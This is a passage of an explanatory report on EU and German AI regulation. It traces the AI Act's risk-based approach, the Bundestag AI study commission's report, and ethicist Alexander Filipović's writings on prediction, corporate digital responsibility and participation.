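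The high-risk duties were also due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The part of the Act that most resembles the upper levels of the pyramid will start more than eight years after the Opinion.

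Germany missed the August 2025 deadline for member states to name their supervisory authorities. The government has since introduced an implementing bill in the Bundestag as paper 21/4594, which is evidence of the bill's introduction but not its passage. The bill gives most of the supervisory work to the Federal Network Agency, the regulator for telecommunications and energy, and creates a centre there to provide expertise to other authorities. That centre resembles the competence centre the Data Ethics Commission wanted, which was the third item vzbv had marked as not implemented.

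### Resemblance and influence

The White Paper is the strongest documented link between the Opinion and EU law, but it shows only that the European Commission knew the scheme. Paul Nemitz was also a personal link, since he was one of the Data Ethics Commission's 16 members and worked in the European Commission's justice department. The European Commission traces its 2021 draft to a promise by its president, Ursula von der Leyen, to the White Paper and the consultation on it, and to requests from the European Parliament and national leaders. Its account does not mention the Data Ethics Commission.

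The risk-based approach had other possible origins. EU product safety law has long imposed stricter checks on more dangerous goods, and the Act borrowed procedures directly from that law. The GDPR requires an impact assessment when data processing is likely to be risky. In 2019, before the Opinion came out, Canada introduced four impact levels for automated decisions by federal authorities. In the White Paper, the European Commission also drew on its own expert group. More than 350 organisations had tested the group's checklist for trustworthy AI.

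The timing is also evidence against direct copying. The European Commission already knew of the five levels in February 2020, when it proposed two classes. It moved to a more graded scheme only after the consultation, in which the German government had asked for one. The Opinion may therefore have influenced the law indirectly, through the German government. That would explain the similar wording in the government's comments, but the government didn't credit the Opinion, and its submission was one of more than 1,200.

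## What has Filipović himself done and said about regulating AI?

Filipović took part in German AI policy through the AI study commission, which the Bundestag set up on 28 June 2018, three weeks before the cabinet created the Data Ethics Commission. Its members were to study how AI would affect society, the economy and working life, and to recommend what the state should do. They published their report as Bundestag paper 19/23700 on 28 October 2020, eight months after the European Commission's White Paper on AI and six months before its draft of the AI Act.

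The report runs to about 800 pages. Two of the members, Lothar Schröder and René Röspel, produced a shorter version for trade unionists by reprinting selected passages word for word (Schröder and Röspel 2020). Schröder had been on the federal board of the services union ver.di, and Röspel was a Social Democratic member of parliament. They chose passages mainly for their relevance to work and union policy, and partly by Schröder's personal preference, so their version is reliable for the report's wording but not for its balance.

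### Two project groups

The subject was so broad that the members split into six project groups, and each wrote its own part of the report. A general part deals with questions common to all six, such as risk, law and ethics. Filipović sat on two of the groups, according to the Bundestag's staffing list of June 2020. Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left Party chaired the one on AI and the state, which covered public administration, security and infrastructure. The other, chaired by Joana Cotar of the AfD, studied AI and the media, including social media, the formation of opinion and democracy.

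Filipović is listed with the CDU/CSU's members in both groups, so the CDU/CSU very probably nominated him, although the list doesn't record nominations. According to his University of Vienna CV, he advised on ethical frameworks for the use of AI in society. That short description doesn't identify any passage of the report as his.

The media group was closest to his own field. Its interim results, in the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Medien“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020), date from seven weeks before the full report. The group wanted measures to ensure that people could find content from publishers, public broadcasters and other quality media on every network. Its members also agreed that citizens needed lasting support in dealing with digital news. The Data Ethics Commission had instead asked the largest platforms to offer users a balanced selection. Either rule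 would require an awkward judgement about which media count as quality media or what counts as balance.

### Risk and criticality

The general part of the report treats transparency similarly to the Opinion. The study commission's members recommended that demands for transparency depend on a system's criticality (*Kritikalität*) in the particular use. The Data Ethics Commission had used the same German word a year earlier and also classified the use rather than the code. The shared word doesn't prove that one body took the idea from the other, since the two had exchanged views and were working on the same questions.

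The same recommendation would limit new rules to high-risk applications, to keep the rules proportionate and avoid placing AI under general suspicion. Bitkom had objected to the Opinion on the same grounds. The limit would presumably have exempted the Opinion's Level 2 example, an online shop whose prices rise with demand, because few people would call such pricing high-risk.

The study commission's members also defined "AI system" more narrowly, as a system that learns from data, whereas the Data Ethics Commission had deliberately included programs that only follow written rules. They wanted Germany to press for a uniform EU strategy that built on the White Paper and covered general and sector-specific risks. They named certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments as possible instruments. This leaves much undecided, because approval by an authority is a very different kind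 of control from a company's voluntary commitment.

The members were more definite about public administration, where they argued from existing German law. Courts must be able to review what the state does, and when an official has discretion, judges need to know the reasons for the decision. The members concluded that authorities could not use a learning system for such decisions while its reasoning remained opaque. Full automation was lawful only where a statute expressly allowed it and dictated the result once certain conditions were met.

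They also considered officials who decide for themselves after seeing an AI system's recommendation. If officials nearly always follow the recommendation, it restricts their freedom to decide, and the Data Ethics Commission called such decisions algorithm-driven. The recommendation may then itself burden the citizen, and the authority might need specific legal permission to use the system. The study commission's members added that the legal answer depended on evidence of how officials actually behave.

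### The ethics chapter

The members started the chapter on ethics from the question of how people want to live in a world with advanced AI. They argued that machines were taking over more human tasks without becoming more responsible, because only a human can bear responsibility. They also warned readers not to expect human qualities from a system just because engineers describe it as "learning" or "judging".

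They also gave a commercial reason for ethics, arguing that principles make people more willing to accept AI and that without acceptance the country will not get the prosperity expected from AI. This is a weaker reason for regulation than the first, since a company might also win acceptance through advertising.

The members cited a survey of the principles in 84 documents on AI ethics. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness in 68. Dignity appeared in 13 and solidarity in 6. Both are central to Catholic social ethics, though such a count is weak evidence of a principle's importance. The members singled out eight principles: autonomy, being human, trust, the common good, responsibility, transparency, justice and freedom from discrimination.

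They counted participation as part of justice, and participation is also a main theme of Filipović's later work. The chapter is a joint text with several sources, so this overlap is not enough to show his influence. Schröder and Röspel marked one of its proposals, a professional ethics for software developers, as a demand from ver.di.

The chapter also proposes including ethical questions in the auditing and certification of AI systems, and creating a set of standards modelled on Germany's corporate governance code. Companies and public authorities would measure their own conduct against these standards, which resemble the Data Ethics Commission's Algorithmic Accountability Code.

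### The dissents

Members of the study commission attached 71 dissenting opinions to their report, along with six replies to those dissents. The Opinion had no dissents, but the study commission included government and opposition politicians who had to agree on a text in the year before a federal election. The totals don't show what the disputes were about or whether Filipović signed any of the dissents. A joint recommendation also doesn't show what each member personally thought.

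Schröder did publish his own assessment, comparing the report with 21 union demands. He found full agreement on 15, including a ban on autonomous weapons and a duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. He found partial agreement on four, and none on state-funded part-time leave for training or on protection for whistleblowers. One of the 15 is a binding check for dangers before anyone uses AI, which is hard to reconcile with a recommendation to regulate only high-risk applications. The best evidence of Filipović's views is what he has published under his own name.

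### Justice to persons

Filipović gave his clearest explanation of why the state should intervene before either commission existed, in *Die Datafizierung der Welt* (Filipović, 2015), an article based on a talk to Germany's Catholic bishops. The article sets out what justice means in his discipline, Christian social ethics. People grow up within technical, administrative and cultural structures they did not choose, and these structures form them, distribute their chances in life and organise what they know. Christian social ethics examines whether the structures do justice to people as persons, which means above all respecting their capacity to act freely and responsibly.

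Filipović thought digital technology was bringing a break with the past similar to industrialisation. In the nineteenth century, work and business changed so much that many people felt unjustly treated, and Christian social teaching developed in response.

His main concern was prediction. He illustrated its power with the example of Matthew Fontaine Maury, an American naval officer who could no longer go to sea after an accident in 1839. Maury collected observations of winds and currents from old logbooks and published them for other captains. Ships made their voyages in half the time and had fewer accidents. Filipović compared smartphone users to Maury's ships because they constantly record data for somebody else to analyse.

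He found this far more troubling when the predictions concerned people. The Bavarian police were using software to send out patrols before a crime had happened, and American programs were calculating which prisoners should be released on probation. As he saw it, people could become guilty before they had done anything, or be freed because of a probability.

Filipović argues that the more institutions trust statistical patterns, the less they rely on theories and on reasons that people have discussed and accepted. He also argues that calculating what someone will probably do leaves no place for that person's freedom to do otherwise. In his view, a society that works this way comes to expect less from criticism, sudden insight and new ideas.

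The second step needs qualifying, because a forecast that a borrower will probably default doesn't remove the borrower's freedom, and may even be correct. The harm comes when a bank or a court acts on the forecast without hearing the person. Filipović's own examples are of this kind, so his argument is stronger against certain uses of prediction than against prediction in general.

He added that people can be autonomous only together, which is why solidarity belongs to justice. He said the common argument that people with nothing to hide need not worry about state surveillance showed a serious lack of solidarity, because some people have good reason to hide their religion, illness or sexual orientation to avoid discrimination. On this view, privacy is partly a duty people owe one another, and an individual's consent to surveillance isn't enough to justify it.

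Filipović concluded that politicians must help shape digital change, because individuals cannot change its structures on their own. This is an argument for regulation, but he didn't propose risk levels, a licensing authority or a particular law.

### What companies owe beyond the law

Four years later, Filipović wrote about companies with Klaus-Dieter Altmeppen, a professor of journalism. *Corporate Digital Responsibility* (Altmeppen and Filipović, 2019) examined the idea that businesses have special responsibilities in a digital economy. The article came out in May 2019, five months before the Opinion, in a journal the two men edited.

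The federal justice ministry had been promoting the concept since 2018, defining it as voluntary action by companies that goes beyond what the law requires and shapes the digital world for society's benefit. The ministry was also one of the two responsible for the Data Ethics Commission, so it was encouraging voluntary measures while asking experts about legal ones.

Altmeppen and Filipović supported the concept but thought its advocates had neglected the word "responsibility". Assigning responsibility requires knowing who is responsible, for which action and consequences, towards whom, before what authority and by what standard. For a newspaper, these questions can usually be answered. For example, an editor is responsible to readers for a false front-page report.

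The answers are much less clear on a digital platform. If a user posts a racist comment on Facebook, the company's service distributes it. Altmeppen and Filipović thought it impossible to decide whether the user or the company was responsible, and described the result with another scholar's phrase, "systematic dilution of responsibility." They added that platforms had no agreed set of standards and hardly any institutions to regulate them. The second complaint applies less now because of the EU laws passed in the following years.

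They also distinguished between responsible conduct that a company is obliged to follow and responsible conduct that it chooses freely. The voluntary kind works only if the company wants to contribute to the common good. This limit matters because a platform that sells advertising has little reason to voluntarily make changes that reduce the time people spend on it.

Filipović and Altmeppen, in *Digitale Verantwortung von Medienunternehmen*, described companies as binding themselves to further rules where the law no longer spells out what to do. Voluntary responsibility therefore builds on the law. They cited employees' freedom from digital surveillance and customers' rights to things they own only online as examples of new responsibilities.

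They proposed building such commitments from three branches of ethics. A news publisher that uses software to choose articles for each reader would need digital ethics to evaluate its use of data and algorithms, media ethics to consider what personalised news does to public debate, and business ethics to address how it organises its responsibility internally. A bank could replace media ethics with the ethics of financial markets. They admitted that combining three such complex fields in a practical tool for managers was demanding.

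Filipović was also a partner in the management consultancy dimension2 economics & philosophy until 2025, according to his University of Vienna profile. In both versions of the text, he and Altmeppen thanked Christopher Koska, whom they listed as belonging to that firm and to their own research centre. This business link may matter when weighing the text's case for corporate responsibility, although both men were open about the concept's weaknesses.

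### AI as a public good

Filipović returned to the subject of politics in May 2025 in *Antiqua et nova*, an essay for the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University in California. The essay reviews a Vatican document of the same name, which two Vatican departments published in January 2025 to explain how human intelligence differs from AI and what follows for ethics.

He praised its picture of human beings as bodily and social creatures as well as thinking ones, but he thought it separated people too sharply from their tools. He argued that humans have always used technology to understand the world and cannot take a purely natural point of view, free of technology. Relationships with machines also change how people see themselves, so he wanted to know which of these relationships matter and what that means for the design of the machines.

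His other objection was political. The Vatican document called for regulation at every level of society, in line with subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones can do themselves. It also criticised the concentration of power over AI in a few companies. Filipović agreed, but regretted that the document left out the debate about global regulation, even in its section on war. He asked, "How can we democratize AI and ensure its status as a public good?"

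The essay ends soon afterwards without an answer. A public good might mean state-owned AI systems, models that anyone can download, or private systems under strict public control, and each would need different laws. Filipović mentioned neither the AI Act nor the Opinion there, so the essay doesn't show what he thought of either.

### Participation

Filipović also discusses the power of AI companies in his article in the Catholic journal *Communio*. In *Bildung und Medien* (2026), he examined how AI changes people's chances of taking part in society, particularly through education and the media. Algorithms now influence what people notice and consider relevant, so access to technology is no longer enough for participation. People must also be able to understand, criticise and help shape the systems that select information for them.

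Filipović argued that participation and freedom depend on social arrangements and that technology alone cannot secure them. A school could, for example, give every pupil equal access to a chatbot. The pupils would still participate little, in his sense, if they couldn't recognise a slanted answer, or if neither they nor their teachers had any say in how the school used the chatbot. Making the chatbot more accurate would do little to solve these problems.

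This means citizens have to learn more than how to operate a program. It also makes education policy part of the response to AI, alongside rules for the companies that supply it. In 2020, the media project group had similarly combined rules on finding quality journalism with support for citizens' skills.

Participation is also prominent in his book *Pragmatismus, Gerechtigkeit, Technikethik* (2026). According to the University of Vienna's publication list, it has three chapters on participatory justice and another on the ethical and social consequences of AI. The subtitle of one chapter distinguishes between having a share in society and contributing to it. A welfare payment can give people a share without letting them contribute, while unpaid users who supply an AI company with training data may get no share in return. That year he also published a chapter on digital sovereignty from the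 perspective of theological ethics, in a volume about social media influencers.
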